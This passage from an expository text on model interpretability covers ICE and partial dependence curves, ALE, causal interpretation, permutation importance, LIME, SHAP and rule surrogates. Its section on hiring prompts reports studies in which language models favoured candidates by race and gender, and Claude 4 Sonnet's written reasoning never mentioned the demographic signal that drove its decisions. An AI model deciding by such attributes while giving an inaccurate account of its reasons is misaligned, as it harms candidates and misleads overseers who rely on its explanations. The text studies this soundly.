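Goldstein and colleagues also used data from a clinical trial that compared cognitive therapy with the antidepressant paroxetine. From the treatment and 37 other features, a model predicted the depression scores of 156 patients after 15 weeks. On average, it predicted about the same score for both treatments. But for individual patients, switching from therapy to the drug changed the prediction by between −3 and +3 points, a clinically significant range. When they coloured the curves by marital status, they found that the model generally predicted better results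 from therapy for married patients and from paroxetine for unmarried ones.

ICE curves that start at different heights can be hard to compare. Goldstein and colleagues suggest subtracting each curve's value at one end of the range, so that all the curves start from zero and differ only in how much they rise or fall. Another version plots each curve's slope, which is the same for every item except where the feature interacts with others. If the curves are parallel everywhere, the model adds the feature's effect to those of the other features, which a partial dependence curve alone cannot show.

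A flexible model can also learn interactions from noise, which is a real concern with 156 patients and 38 features. Goldstein and colleagues offer a visual test for this. They fit a model without the suspected interaction, use it to generate 19 artificial datasets, train the original kind of model on each and draw the ICE curves. They then place the real chart among the 19 artificial ones. If no interaction exists, a viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking out the real chart. The real chart was easy to identify in the depression data. In a second example, which related the acidity of white wines to their predicted quality, it could easily be mistaken for an artificial one. The test requires training 19 new models, so someone who can only query the original model cannot run it.

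With a large dataset, thousands of curves cover the chart, so analysts can draw a random selection or group similar curves. *PDPilot*, a tool from Northeastern University that runs in Jupyter notebooks, clusters ICE curves. It also ranks and filters the charts, because a model with many features produces too many to examine. A user can highlight a cluster in one chart and see where the same items lie in all the others.

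### When features move together

Partial dependence combines every value of the chosen feature with every applicant's other features. If the features are correlated, many of these combinations never occur. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Changing pregnancy status without regard to sex produces predictions for pregnant men.

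Two models can make identical predictions for every real item and still have very different partial dependence curves. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the first model is f = x₁x₂. When a program sets x₁ to v in every item, x₂ keeps its original values, which average 0.5, so the partial dependence is v/2. The second model adds the term 10(x₁ − x₂)², which is zero for every real item because x₁ equals x₂. But partial dependence uses items in which the features differ, so the term raises the curve by the average of 10(v − x₂)², which is 10(v² − v + 1/3). This is 3.33 at v = 0 and v = 1, and 0.83 at v = 0.5. The first model's curve is a gentle upward line, and the second's is a deep U.

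A loan model could end up with such a term even though nobody would add it on purpose, because training places little constraint on what a model does where there is no data. Hooker and Mentch studied this problem with simulated data in which the outcome depended only on x₁, apart from a little noise, and x₂ was strongly correlated with x₁. They trained 100 random forests on 200 items each. Near the data, the forests' predictions depended almost entirely on x₁, as they should. In the empty corners, where one feature was high and the other low, the predictions also depended on x₂.

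This happens because of how trees make predictions. Each tree divides the space of items into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training items in the same rectangle. If a rectangle covers an empty corner, all its training items lie outside that corner, often at one end of the data. Some trees therefore predict a high value in the corner and others a low one, depending on which feature they happened to split on. Averaging the trees makes x₂ look relevant.

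Neural networks had a different problem. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data of the same kind, the predictions varied much more away from the data than near it, so a curve that passes through a region away from the data may look different after retraining. Linear regression had neither problem, because its slope is the same everywhere. The curves become misleading when a flexible model is combined with correlated features, which is common.

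Partial dependence still correctly describes the function f. A bank that expects fraudulent applications with strange combinations of features would want to know how the model behaves in regions without data. But it is a mistake to read the curve as a summary of how the model treats ordinary applicants.

### Accumulated local effects

One way to avoid unrealistic items is to average the outcomes of real items whose x₁ is close to v. In the example above, the result is v², because x₂ also equals v. However, this curve attributes the effect of x₂ to x₁. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) compares this error to omitting a relevant variable from a regression. In one of its simulations, the outcome was x₁ + x₂² and the two features were nearly equal. Averaging produced almost the same curve for both, although the effect of x₁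 is linear and that of x₂ is quadratic.

Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), measures small changes near real items and adds them up:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals, usually with about the same number of items in each.
2. For each item in an interval, get the model's outcome with the feature at the upper edge of the interval and again at the lower edge, and subtract the second from the first.
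3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add the averages from the lowest interval up to the value of interest.

If interval k runs from z₍ₖ₋₁₎ to zₖ and contains nₖ items, its contribution to the curve is

(1/nₖ) × the sum, over items i in the interval, of [f(zₖ, cᵢ) − f(z₍ₖ₋₁₎, cᵢ)]

Finally, the program shifts the whole curve up or down so that its average over the data is zero. The subtraction in the second step separates the two features because both outcomes use the same x₂, so anything x₂ adds by itself cancels out.

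Two intervals are enough to work through the example with f = x₁x₂. Items between 0 and 0.5 have an average x₂ of 0.25, so moving x₁ across that interval changes the outcome by 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 on average. Items between 0.5 and 1 have an average x₂ of 0.75, so the average change is 0.375. Adding up these changes gives a curve that, before the final shift, is 0 at x₁ = 0, 0.125 at x₁ = 0.5 and 0.5 at x₁ = 1. As the intervals get narrower, the curve approaches v²/2. The extra term 10(x₁ − x₂)² does not change this curve, because the term's slope is zero wherever x₁ equals x₂.

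| x₁ | Partial dependence | Average of real items | ALE before shifting | Partial dependence with the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.83 |

In Apley's simulations, ALE recovered the true effects much more accurately than partial dependence. One test used a tree with 100 leaves, trained on 200 items with the outcome x₁ + x₂². A second used neural networks, retrained on 50 new datasets with some noise in the outcome. The ALE curves were close to the true line and parabola every time, while many partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

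ALE also needs fewer predictions than partial dependence. It makes two per item regardless of the number of intervals, so a curve for 1,000 items takes 2,000 predictions, compared with 100,000 for partial dependence on a grid of 100 values. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which presents a rule-based prediction method, uses ALE with 20 intervals to show how each continuous feature affects a survival model's predictions. The vertical axis of its charts is the logarithm of a patient's relative risk.

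A reader cannot use an ALE curve to predict what a large change would do to one applicant, though, because different items supply different parts of the curve. In the example, the curve rises by 0.5 from one end to the other, but over the same range the prediction would rise by 1 for an item with x₂ = 1 and not at all for an item with x₂ = 0. Wide intervals bring back some unrealistic items, while narrow ones contain so few items that the averages become noisy. A feature such as occupation has no natural order, so the analyst has to choose one before dividing it into intervals.

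ALE does not reveal hidden interactions either. When x₂ is equally likely to be −1 or +1 at every value of x₁, the upward and downward changes cancel, and the ALE curve is as flat as the partial dependence curve. Apley also considers f = x₁x₂ with two correlated, normally distributed features. In that case partial dependence is flat and ALE is a parabola, and Apley argues that neither is clearly the better summary. Each feature's effect depends so strongly on the other that a curve for one of them means little by itself.

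### Other remedies for extrapolation

The simplest remedy is to keep the original curves and mark where the data lie. Goldstein and colleagues put a dot on each ICE curve at the item's real value, which makes it clear that the rest of the curve is hypothetical. In their wine example, as pH increased, predicted quality fell and then rose again for many low-alcohol wines. The rising part had no dots, which suggested that the model was applying a pattern from stronger wines. The dots do not show how far from the real value a curve remains trustworthy, so an analyst must estimate which values are plausible given the item's other features. A histogram under the chart helps even less, because it does not show which values occur together. Data can include many 19-year-olds and many people with thirty years of employment, but no 19-year-olds with thirty years of employment.

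Hooker and Mentch warn that averaging only the plausible parts of the ICE curves could be strongly misleading. Different items would then contribute to the average at different values of x₁, so a change caused by x₂ could look like an effect of x₁.

Conditional methods replace a feature's value with one drawn from the values that are plausible given the rest of the record. A program might give a 19-year-old one year of employment, or none, but never thirty. This requires a second model that describes how the features depend on one another. Hooker and Mentch could calculate these dependencies exactly because they had generated the data themselves, which is rarely possible with real data. According to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), scores that rank features often differ drastically depending on whether the method accounts for correlations between features,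 and both kinds of score have serious shortcomings.

Another option is to remove the feature, train a new model and see how much accuracy falls. The new model never has to predict for unrealistic items. *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), the revised version of the 2019 paper, states the main requirement in its subtitle: "variable importance requires at least one more model". Retraining also needs the training data, which an outside auditor seldom has, and it produces a score for the feature instead of a curve. If two features carry the same information, removing either one barely affects accuracy, so both can look unimportant even when the original model relies on them heavily.

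Regional plots divide the items into groups and draw a separate partial dependence curve for each. With f = x₁x₂ and x₂ equal to −1 or +1, splitting the items by x₂ replaces one flat line with a rising line and a falling one. Splitting can also reduce extrapolation if each curve covers only its own group's range. In the example where x₁ and x₂ are equal, if the split is at 0.5, the lower group's curve runs from 0 to 0.5 and never combines a low x₁ with a high x₂. The extra term then adds at most 0.83 to the curve, compared with 3.33 before. However, the analyst has more charts to read and must decide where to split. A program that searches many possible splits may also find groups that differ only by chance.

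### Curves as controls in Prospector

Most of these charts are static and describe a whole dataset. *Interacting with Predictions* (Krause, Perer and Ng, 2016) presents Prospector, a tool that makes partial dependence interactive. A team of data scientists used it to improve models that predict diabetes. When a user selects a patient, Prospector lists the patient's features and draws a coloured bar for each. The colour at each point shows the risk the model predicts for that value, and a round marker that the user can drag shows the patient's own value. A bar takes up less space than a curve, so many features fit on one screen, but small differences are harder to judge from colours than from heights.

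When Prospector has information about which values are impossible, it greys them out, and a marker dragged onto one snaps back to the last possible value. For a high-risk patient, it can also suggest changes by placing a white marker on each bar at a value that would lower the predicted risk. It lists the features with the largest effects first.

These suggestions change one feature at a time, so they can miss useful combinations. The applicant in the loan example would still be refused after only buying a home or only clearing the debt, but would be approved after doing both. The suggestions can also repeat faults in the data. For example, lowering a patient's glucose from high to average could reduce the predicted risk only because the average usually stood for a missing measurement, as in the curve described earlier.

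### The model's response and the world's

The bar shows only that the model's prediction will fall if the patient's glucose does, though a doctor might read the suggested change as medical advice for lowering the risk of diabetes. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) describes a well-known case in which the pattern a model learned was not a causal effect. The model, trained on hospital records, learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die, because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. The pattern was real, but anyone who concluded from it that asthma protects people could have withheld the care that kept these patients alive.

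Under certain conditions, a partial dependence curve does describe the world. Zhao and Hastie point out that its formula is the same as one that the computer scientist Judea Pearl derived for estimating causal effects from observational data, known as the back-door adjustment. Pearl's formula gives the average outcome if someone could set a feature to v for everybody:

E[Y | do(X = v)] = the average, over the other features C, of E[Y | X = v, C]

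The "do" means that someone changes X rather than only observing its value. If the model accurately predicts the expected outcome, f(v, c) can replace the expectation on the right, and the result is partial dependence.

The formula gives a causal effect only if none of the other features is a consequence of X and together they account for everything that influences both X and the outcome. Establishing either condition requires knowing how the features came about; the model's predictions are not enough. In Zhao and Hastie's simplest example, studying longer raises a student's grade. A model that predicts study time from grades would have a rising curve, but giving students extra points would not make them study more.

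Zhao and Hastie applied this reasoning to house prices in 506 areas around Boston. Air pollution is unlikely to cause the other features in the data, such as the number of rooms or the crime rate, so the first condition is plausible. They trained three kinds of model, and the partial dependence curves indicated that prices hardly respond to pollution until it reaches a fairly high level, where prices drop. Nearly all the ICE curves for the random forest drop at the same point. Pollution could cause the drop, but so could some unmeasured feature of those areas, and Zhao and Hastie do not decide between the two explanations.

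In the raw data, houses further from the city's employment centres cost more. But in the ICE curves, which hold crime and the other features fixed, the predicted price fell as distance increased, mostly very close to the centres. Both results can be right, because the raw data include effects of distance that pass through other features, which the curves exclude. For example, living further out may bring lower crime, which raises the price, while the distance itself lowers it.

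Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models”*, distinguishes explaining a model from explaining the world, and shows that even explaining the model can depend on causal assumptions. Suppose a model simply returns x₂, which is either −1 or +1. Overwriting x₁ in the model's input doesn't change its output. But if x₂ is the product of x₁ and some other random sign, changing x₁ in the world would change x₂ and therefore the output. The data and the model are the same whether or not x₁ affects x₂ in this way, so no chart made from them can show which is true.

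Even where the causal conditions hold, the curve is only as reliable as the model. Zhao and Hastie used three methods to predict the fuel economy of cars. All three curves showed a small effect from slower acceleration, but they differed in whether it raised or lowered fuel economy. Zhao and Hastie recommend using such curves to suggest causal hypotheses, then testing them with experiments or carefully designed observational studies.

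### Changing one attribute of a prompt

When the input is text rather than a table, an analyst can change one attribute of the person a prompt describes and keep the rest of the prompt fixed. Economists have long tested employers this way, by sending out résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. Applied to a language model, the method gives each résumé an ICE curve with one point per name. Averaging these curves gives a partial dependence curve, and the difference between any two of its points is the average effect of switching between those names.

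Broadly similar tests have produced mixed results. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), an early-stage study that varied the details of freelancers' profiles, found that the model it tested gave little weight to gender or ethnicity. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared several language models with a system built for hiring and found significant demographic biases in the language models. Differences in the models, the tasks or the wording around the résumé could explain the disagreement.

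In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested the effect of that wording. They took 111 real résumés from information technology workers and changed the names to suggest that the candidate was Black or white and male or female. They told each model to act as a screening agent and decide whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt also included one of four instructions against discrimination, and the main results average over all four.

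With simple prompts, the instructions appeared to work. The four open models tested, from the Gemma and Mistral families, had racial gaps in interview rates of less than about 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With details from Meta, the gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gender gaps were generally smaller.

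These are interactions, because the effect of a name depends on the rest of the prompt. They were also hard to predict. The gap disappeared when the three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before answering. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates, although for that test Karvonen and Marks replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected almost everyone, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Removing Meta's language about diversity, which they had suspected of causing the bias, left the gaps about the same size. Averaging over the four instructions also hid some variation, since the gap reached 15 points for some combinations of model, context and instruction.

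The average gap can also hide changes in individual decisions. If a new name turned ten refusals into interviews and ten interviews into refusals, the interview rate would stay the same even though twenty decisions had changed. Comparing each résumé with its own altered copy reveals these changes. Karvonen and Marks did this for Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. They found 63 résumés for which the decision depended on the demographic signal and read the model's reasoning for each. The reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so in this test, reading it without comparing outcomes would have missed the bias.

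The simple prompts, like an unrealistic loan applicant, did not resemble real inputs, so good results on them were a poor guide to how a hiring system behaves in use. Karvonen and Marks's longer prompts are more realistic but still lack detailed job descriptions, and the study covers only two racial groups and two genders. The figures are for models from 2024 and 2025, which newer ones have since replaced.

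Removing names from résumés might not remove the effect. In another test, Karvonen and Marks left out the names and added one line saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. The open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges Howard and Morehouse over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. A college also signals prestige and region, so this comparison isolates race less well than changing only the name on a résumé.

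Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' internal activity. They used separate prompts that stated or implied people's race and gender to find patterns of activity that differed between the groups, and set those patterns to a neutral midpoint while the models read the résumés. This greatly reduced the preference for the historically Black colleges, which is evidence that the models were responding at least partly to race. An analyst who can only query the models could instead test many more colleges, matched for prestige and region, but any two colleges will still differ in other ways.

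## Showing many features against the outcome

A curve for one feature takes little computation, but the amount rises steeply when an analyst varies several features at once, because ten values for each of d features make 10ᵈ combinations. If the analyst averages each combination over 1,000 background items, as partial dependence does, two features take 100,000 calls to the model and six take a billion. A chart of six features would also be unreadable. Methods for showing many features therefore summarise the model. They may keep one number per feature, describe the model only near one item, or replace it with a short list of rules.

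Two small models, f = x₁x₂ and g = 0.75x₁ + 0.75x₂ − 0.5, help to show what each summary loses. The features x₁ and x₂ are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both models average 0.25 over the four items and return 1 when the two features are 1. But the features interact in f, where x₁ matters only if x₂ is 1. In g, each feature adds the same amount regardless of the other's value.

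### Measuring interactions

Partial dependence extends easily to two features. The program sets both to chosen values in every item, averages the outcomes and draws the result as a heat map or a surface. The surface adds something to the two single-feature curves only if the features interact. Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic, from *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008), measures how much. First, the program shifts the surface and both curves so that each averages zero over the data. Without an interaction, the surface would then equal the sum of the curves, so the statistic compares the two:

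H² = Σ [PD₁₂(x₁, x₂) − PD₁(x₁) − PD₂(x₂)]² / Σ PD₁₂(x₁, x₂)²

Both sums run over the items in the data. For f, the shifted surface is 0.75 at (1, 1) and −0.25 at the other three items, while each curve rises from −0.25 to 0.25. The sum of the curves differs from the surface by 0.25 at every item, so the numerator is 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. The denominator is 0.75, so H² for f is one third, compared with zero for g.

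With 1,000 items, computing the surface for one pair of features at every item's own values takes a million calls to the model, and twenty features make 190 pairs. Friedman and Popescu therefore begin with a version of the statistic that tests whether a feature interacts with any other feature. The analyst then tests only pairs of features that do. Another version tests whether three features interact jointly, beyond what their pairs explain.

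H² is the share of the surface's variance that comes from interaction, so a pair that barely affects the outcome can still score high. Dividing the interaction's variance by the variance of the whole model's output instead corrects this. A high score can also reflect an interaction in the model that doesn't exist in the world. If x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal in the data, so are x₁² and x₁x₂, and the trained model may use either.

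Noise in the training data can also produce interactions in a model. To find out how large H gets by chance, Friedman and Popescu train new models on artificial data without interactions. Goldstein and colleagues do something similar for their visual test of ICE curves.

### Permutation importance

Ranking features takes far fewer model calls than mapping their interactions. Breiman introduced permutation importance in *Random Forests* (2001). The analyst shuffles one feature's values among the items, keeps the other features fixed and measures how much worse the predictions become. If a loan model is wrong about 10% of applicants, and about 20% after the analyst shuffles their incomes, the importance of income is 10 percentage points. For 1,000 items and twenty features, shuffling each feature once takes 20,000 calls, plus 1,000 for the unshuffled data. The method requires the true outcomes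 as well as the model's predictions, because it measures a loss of accuracy.

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) divides the two errors instead of subtracting them, which gives income a score of 2. A score of 1 means the model's accuracy does not depend on the feature. The score can fall below 1, for instance when the model's predictions rise with a feature that actually lowers the outcome. The ratio is undefined for a model that makes no errors.

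Importance scores are not shares of a whole. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) state in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that, with squared error and a perfect model, half of a feature's importance equals the average variance that remains when every other feature is fixed. For f, half of the importance is 0.125 for each of the two features. These figures add up to 0.25, which is more than the total variance of f, 0.1875, because the interaction counts towards both.

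Shuffling also creates impossible records, as partial dependence does. These records don't distort the scores for linear regression, where Hooker and colleagues prove that a feature's average score depends only on its coefficient and its spread. For other models, Borgonovo and colleagues propose restricted shuffling. Their program converts each feature to a normal distribution by rank, predicts it from the other features, shuffles only the prediction errors and converts the results back. If the dependence between the features has the form of a multivariate normal distribution, the new records follow the same distribution as the real ones. But the scores then measure only the information that a feature does not share with others, so they understate the importance of features that nearly duplicate each other, just as retraining without a feature does.

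Even a correct score describes only one model. Equally accurate models can rely on different features, so Fisher and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all models of a given class that predict nearly as well as a reference model. They applied this method to COMPAS, a proprietary program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Without access to the program, they studied models that predict its scores, and concluded that race, sex and features that stand in for them were probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion assumes that at least one accurate model in their class relies on these features as much as COMPAS does, which nobody outside the company could check.

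### LIME

An importance score covers a whole dataset, so it cannot explain why a model refused one particular applicant. LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour around a single item. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation as the simple model h that minimises

L(f, h, πₓ) + Ω(h)

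Here L measures how badly h imitates f near the item x, πₓ gives each neighbouring item a weight according to its similarity to x, and Ω penalises complexity. For a text classifier, the procedure is as follows:

1. Delete a random selection of words from the document, and repeat this thousands of times.
2. Send each altered document z to the classifier and record f(z).
3. Give each one the weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
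4. Choose up to K words with the lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero.
5. Fit a linear formula to those words by minimising the sum of πₓ(z) × [f(z) − h(z′)]², where z′ records which words are present.

Each coefficient becomes a bar in a chart. With 5,000 altered items, explaining a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from an image network took about ten minutes.

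To test LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any item, so that they knew which features mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of these features on average. They also applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training documents, almost always in those about atheism. On a separate collection of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%.

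One explanation reveals little about the model as a whole, and reading thousands would take too long. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore choose a small set of items whose explanations together cover as many important features as possible. The program adds one item at a time, choosing the one that increases coverage the most. This guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

The bars in a LIME chart depend on how the analyst defines "near". Suppose the item being explained is (1, 1), deletion sets a feature to 0, and all four possible items appear equally often in the sample. An item with one feature deleted gets weight a, and the item with both deleted gets a². For f, the best-fitting line then gives each feature a coefficient of 1/(1 + a), which is 0.53 if a is 0.9 and 0.91 if a is 0.1. For g, which is already linear, the coefficient is 0.75 for any a. An analyst who chose a = 1/3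 would get bars of 0.75 for both models.

Random sampling adds further variation, since two runs on the same item delete different words. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) concludes that LIME's explanations contain sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because distant items get little weight. More samples reduce this noise, but they do not help with the choice of σ, which changes the quantity that LIME estimates. Ribeiro and colleagues also suggest reporting how well h fits the sampled outcomes. A poor fit indicates that no straight line describes the model near this item, but it would not reveal an unsuitable choice of units, such as image patches for a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", where no set of patches can explain the label.

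### Shapley attributions and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who achieve more together than separately. In model inspection, the features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between an item's outcome and the average outcome. The calculation starts with every feature unknown, reveals the features one at a time and credits each with the change in the expected outcome. When features interact, the credit depends on the order, so the method averages over all orders. For f at (1, 1):

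| Order | Average outcome | After one feature | After both | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Mean of both orders | | | | 0.375 | 0.375 |

For g at the same item, revealing either feature adds 0.75 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.375 in either order. The two models therefore produce the same chart, which starts at 0.25, adds 0.375 twice and ends at 1. But setting x₁ to 0 lowers the outcome to 0 under f and to 0.25 under g. An attribution divides an existing outcome among the features without predicting what would happen if a feature changed. The theorems in the next section show that this limitation is general.

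With M features, the attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected outcome when only the features in S are known. Twenty features have 1,048,576 subsets, so programs usually estimate the sum from a sample.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this formula. They consider all explanations that assign one number to each feature, including LIME's, and show that only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The starting value plus the attributions equals the item's outcome. A missing feature gets zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution does not fall.

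LIME's usual settings do not guarantee these properties, so it generally disagrees with SHAP. Lundberg and Lee found weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values, a method they call Kernel SHAP. With four features, each subset of one or three gets a weight of 0.25, and each subset of two gets 0.125. The empty and full sets get infinite weight, which forces the regression to match the model exactly on those two sets. LIME's own weights fall as more of the item is removed. The three properties are a reason to prefer SHAP for dividing a total, but they do not make it better at showing how the model responds to small changes.

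#### What "unknown" means

Most models cannot make a prediction with a feature missing, so SHAP usually fills in values from a set of background items and averages the resulting predictions. The choice of background can greatly change the chart. Suppose x₁ stands for a high income, x₂ for owning a home, and f approves only applicants with both. If the background contains all four kinds of applicant equally, an applicant with both features gets an attribution of 0.375 for each. If it contains only people with neither, each feature gets 0.5. If it contains only home owners, half of them with high incomes, income gets 0.5 and ownership gets zero. All three charts are correct, but they use different comparisons, so readers can't properly interpret a SHAP chart unless its author states the background.

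Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by conditional expectation, in which the unknown features take values that are plausible given the known ones. Estimating those values is difficult, so programs often treat the features as independent. Borgonovo and colleagues point out that when features are correlated, this creates the same kind of unrealistic records as partial dependence.

Using the conditional expectation also has a drawback. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal and a model returns x₁. At (1, 1), the independent version gives x₁ an attribution of 0.5 and x₂ zero, which matches the formula. The conditional version gives each 0.25, even though the model ignores x₂, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. An analyst checking whether a loan model uses race directly would want the independent version, while someone asking what information about race the model's outcomes carry might prefer the conditional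 one.

#### The usual plots

*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that later work added visual explanations to SHAP. A waterfall plot shows one item. It starts at the average outcome and adds a bar for each feature until it reaches the model's outcome. A beeswarm plot shows many items, with a row for each feature and a dot for each item. The dot's horizontal position shows the attribution, and its colour shows whether the feature's value was high or low. A scatter plot plots one feature's value against its attribution.

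Plotting many items can separate models that look alike at one. These are the attributions of x₁ at all four items:

| Item (x₁, x₂) | Under f | Under g |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| (1, 0) | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| (0, 1) | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| (0, 0) | −0.125 | −0.375 |

In a scatter plot for g, all items with x₁ = 1 lie at the same height. For f, they lie at two heights, and this vertical spread is a sign that x₁ interacts with another feature. Colouring the dots by x₂ would show which one. At (1, 0), the chart for f shows x₁ raising the outcome by 0.125, although changing x₁ to 0 would leave the outcome at 0.

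### Rules that imitate the model

Rules can show combinations of features that a list of separate numbers cannot. *RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) trains a list of rules to imitate a classifier, using only the classifier's outputs. It estimates how the features are distributed in the training data, draws new items from that distribution, labels them with the classifier and fits the rules to those labels. It estimates the distribution of the discrete features by counting the combinations that occur, so it never generates a combination of, say, sex and pregnancy that is absent from the training data.

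The rules in the list apply from top to bottom, each only to items that no earlier rule has matched. For loans, the list might begin "if income is below 30,000 and there are two or more late payments, refuse", and continue "otherwise, if the applicant owns a home, approve". A reader who looks at the second rule alone would wrongly conclude that the model approves every homeowner.

A model that imitates another is called a surrogate, and Ming and colleagues measure its success by fidelity:

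fidelity = the number of items on which the rules and the model agree / the number of items

Ming and colleagues tested the method on seven public datasets, using neural networks with one, two and four hidden layers and support vector machines, which are also hard to interpret. Average fidelity ranged from 86.8% to 97.9%. On a bank marketing dataset, it fell from 96.4% for a network with one hidden layer to 89.1% for one with four. Drawing more samples from the estimated distribution generally raised fidelity but made the rule lists much longer. They therefore increase the number of samples until fidelity is good or the list passes an acceptable length, such as 60 rules.

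A rule can match most of a model's decisions without explaining them. If a model refuses 90% of applicants, the rule "refuse everyone" has a fidelity of 90%. Models with different scores can also produce the same labels. With a cut-off at 0.5, the rule "approve if x₁ and x₂ are both 1" reproduces the labels of both f and g perfectly, although only f contains an interaction.

RuleMatrix displays each rule as a row and each feature as a column, so a reader can scan down a column to find every condition on a feature such as income. In each cell, a small histogram shows the feature's distribution and highlights the range that the rule covers. A branching flow beside the matrix shows how many items each rule catches. At the end of the row, one chart shows the rule's fidelity to the model, and another shows where the model's predictions were wrong, so the reader can tell whether a rule misrepresents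 the model or accurately describes a mistaken one. Filters hide rules that cover few items or separate the classes poorly, and Ming and colleagues consider lists of over 100 rules manageable with these filters.

*RuleExplorer* (2024) uses a similar matrix, but only for ensembles of decision trees. It first shows representative rules, then shows more rules as an indented tree when the user zooms in.

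### Grouping items by what changes the outcome

Doctors and data scientists at a New York hospital wanted to know which patients a model predicted would be admitted from the emergency department, and why. Each patient's features were the medications they had received. Grouping patients by the model's scores alone, which the research team had tried earlier, mostly reflected patterns in the data and not the model's decisions. In *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations*, Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues (2017) instead looked for a small set of medications whose removal from a patient's record would reverse the prediction.

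Their program, adapted from an algorithm by Martens and Provost, repeatedly removes whichever medication changes the score most, until the prediction flips. If no single removal changes the score, it removes a medication at random. Afterwards, it restores any medication whose removal was unnecessary. If the prediction never flips, the explanation is the patient's whole list. The program never adds medications, because an unrelated drug with a strong effect could outweigh the original record. The calculation can take hours, even for small datasets.

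The result contains nothing unnecessary, but a smaller set may exist. Suppose removing drugs A and B together would flip a prediction, while removing either alone has no effect. Removing C, D or E lowers the score slightly, and removing all three also flips the prediction. The program would remove C, D and E and miss the pair. Ribeiro and colleagues found a related weakness when they compared LIME with a similar procedure. On decision trees, where changing one feature often has no effect, step-by-step removal recovered far fewer of the important features than LIME did.

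Each row of the display represents a group of patients with the same explanation. It lists up to three medications, the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, the size of the group and an odds ratio, which compares the group's odds of admission with those of the other patients. In the first dataset, ibuprofen explained the predictions for 231 patients, and the hospital had admitted 13 of them. The antibiotic vancomycin explained the predictions for 185 patients, and the hospital had admitted 136 of them. Both results make medical sense, since ibuprofen treats minor pain and vancomycin treats serious infections.

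The results were less reassuring for the largest group, the 313 patients whose predictions were explained by sodium chloride, the salt solution in an intravenous drip. The hospital had admitted 99 of them, close to the overall rate, and the model made many errors. When Krause and colleagues opened the individual records, they saw that the model predicted discharge for patients who had received only the drip and admission for those who had also received other drugs. The row was labeled with the feature that could reverse the prediction, but the direction of its effect depended on the rest of the record.

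### Interactions among the parts of a prompt

Interactions such as the one between "not" and "bad" are more common in long prompts and harder to find. Testing every group of words is impossible, since a prompt of 100 words contains about 75 million groups of five. Earlier methods for measuring interactions could handle only about 20 features.

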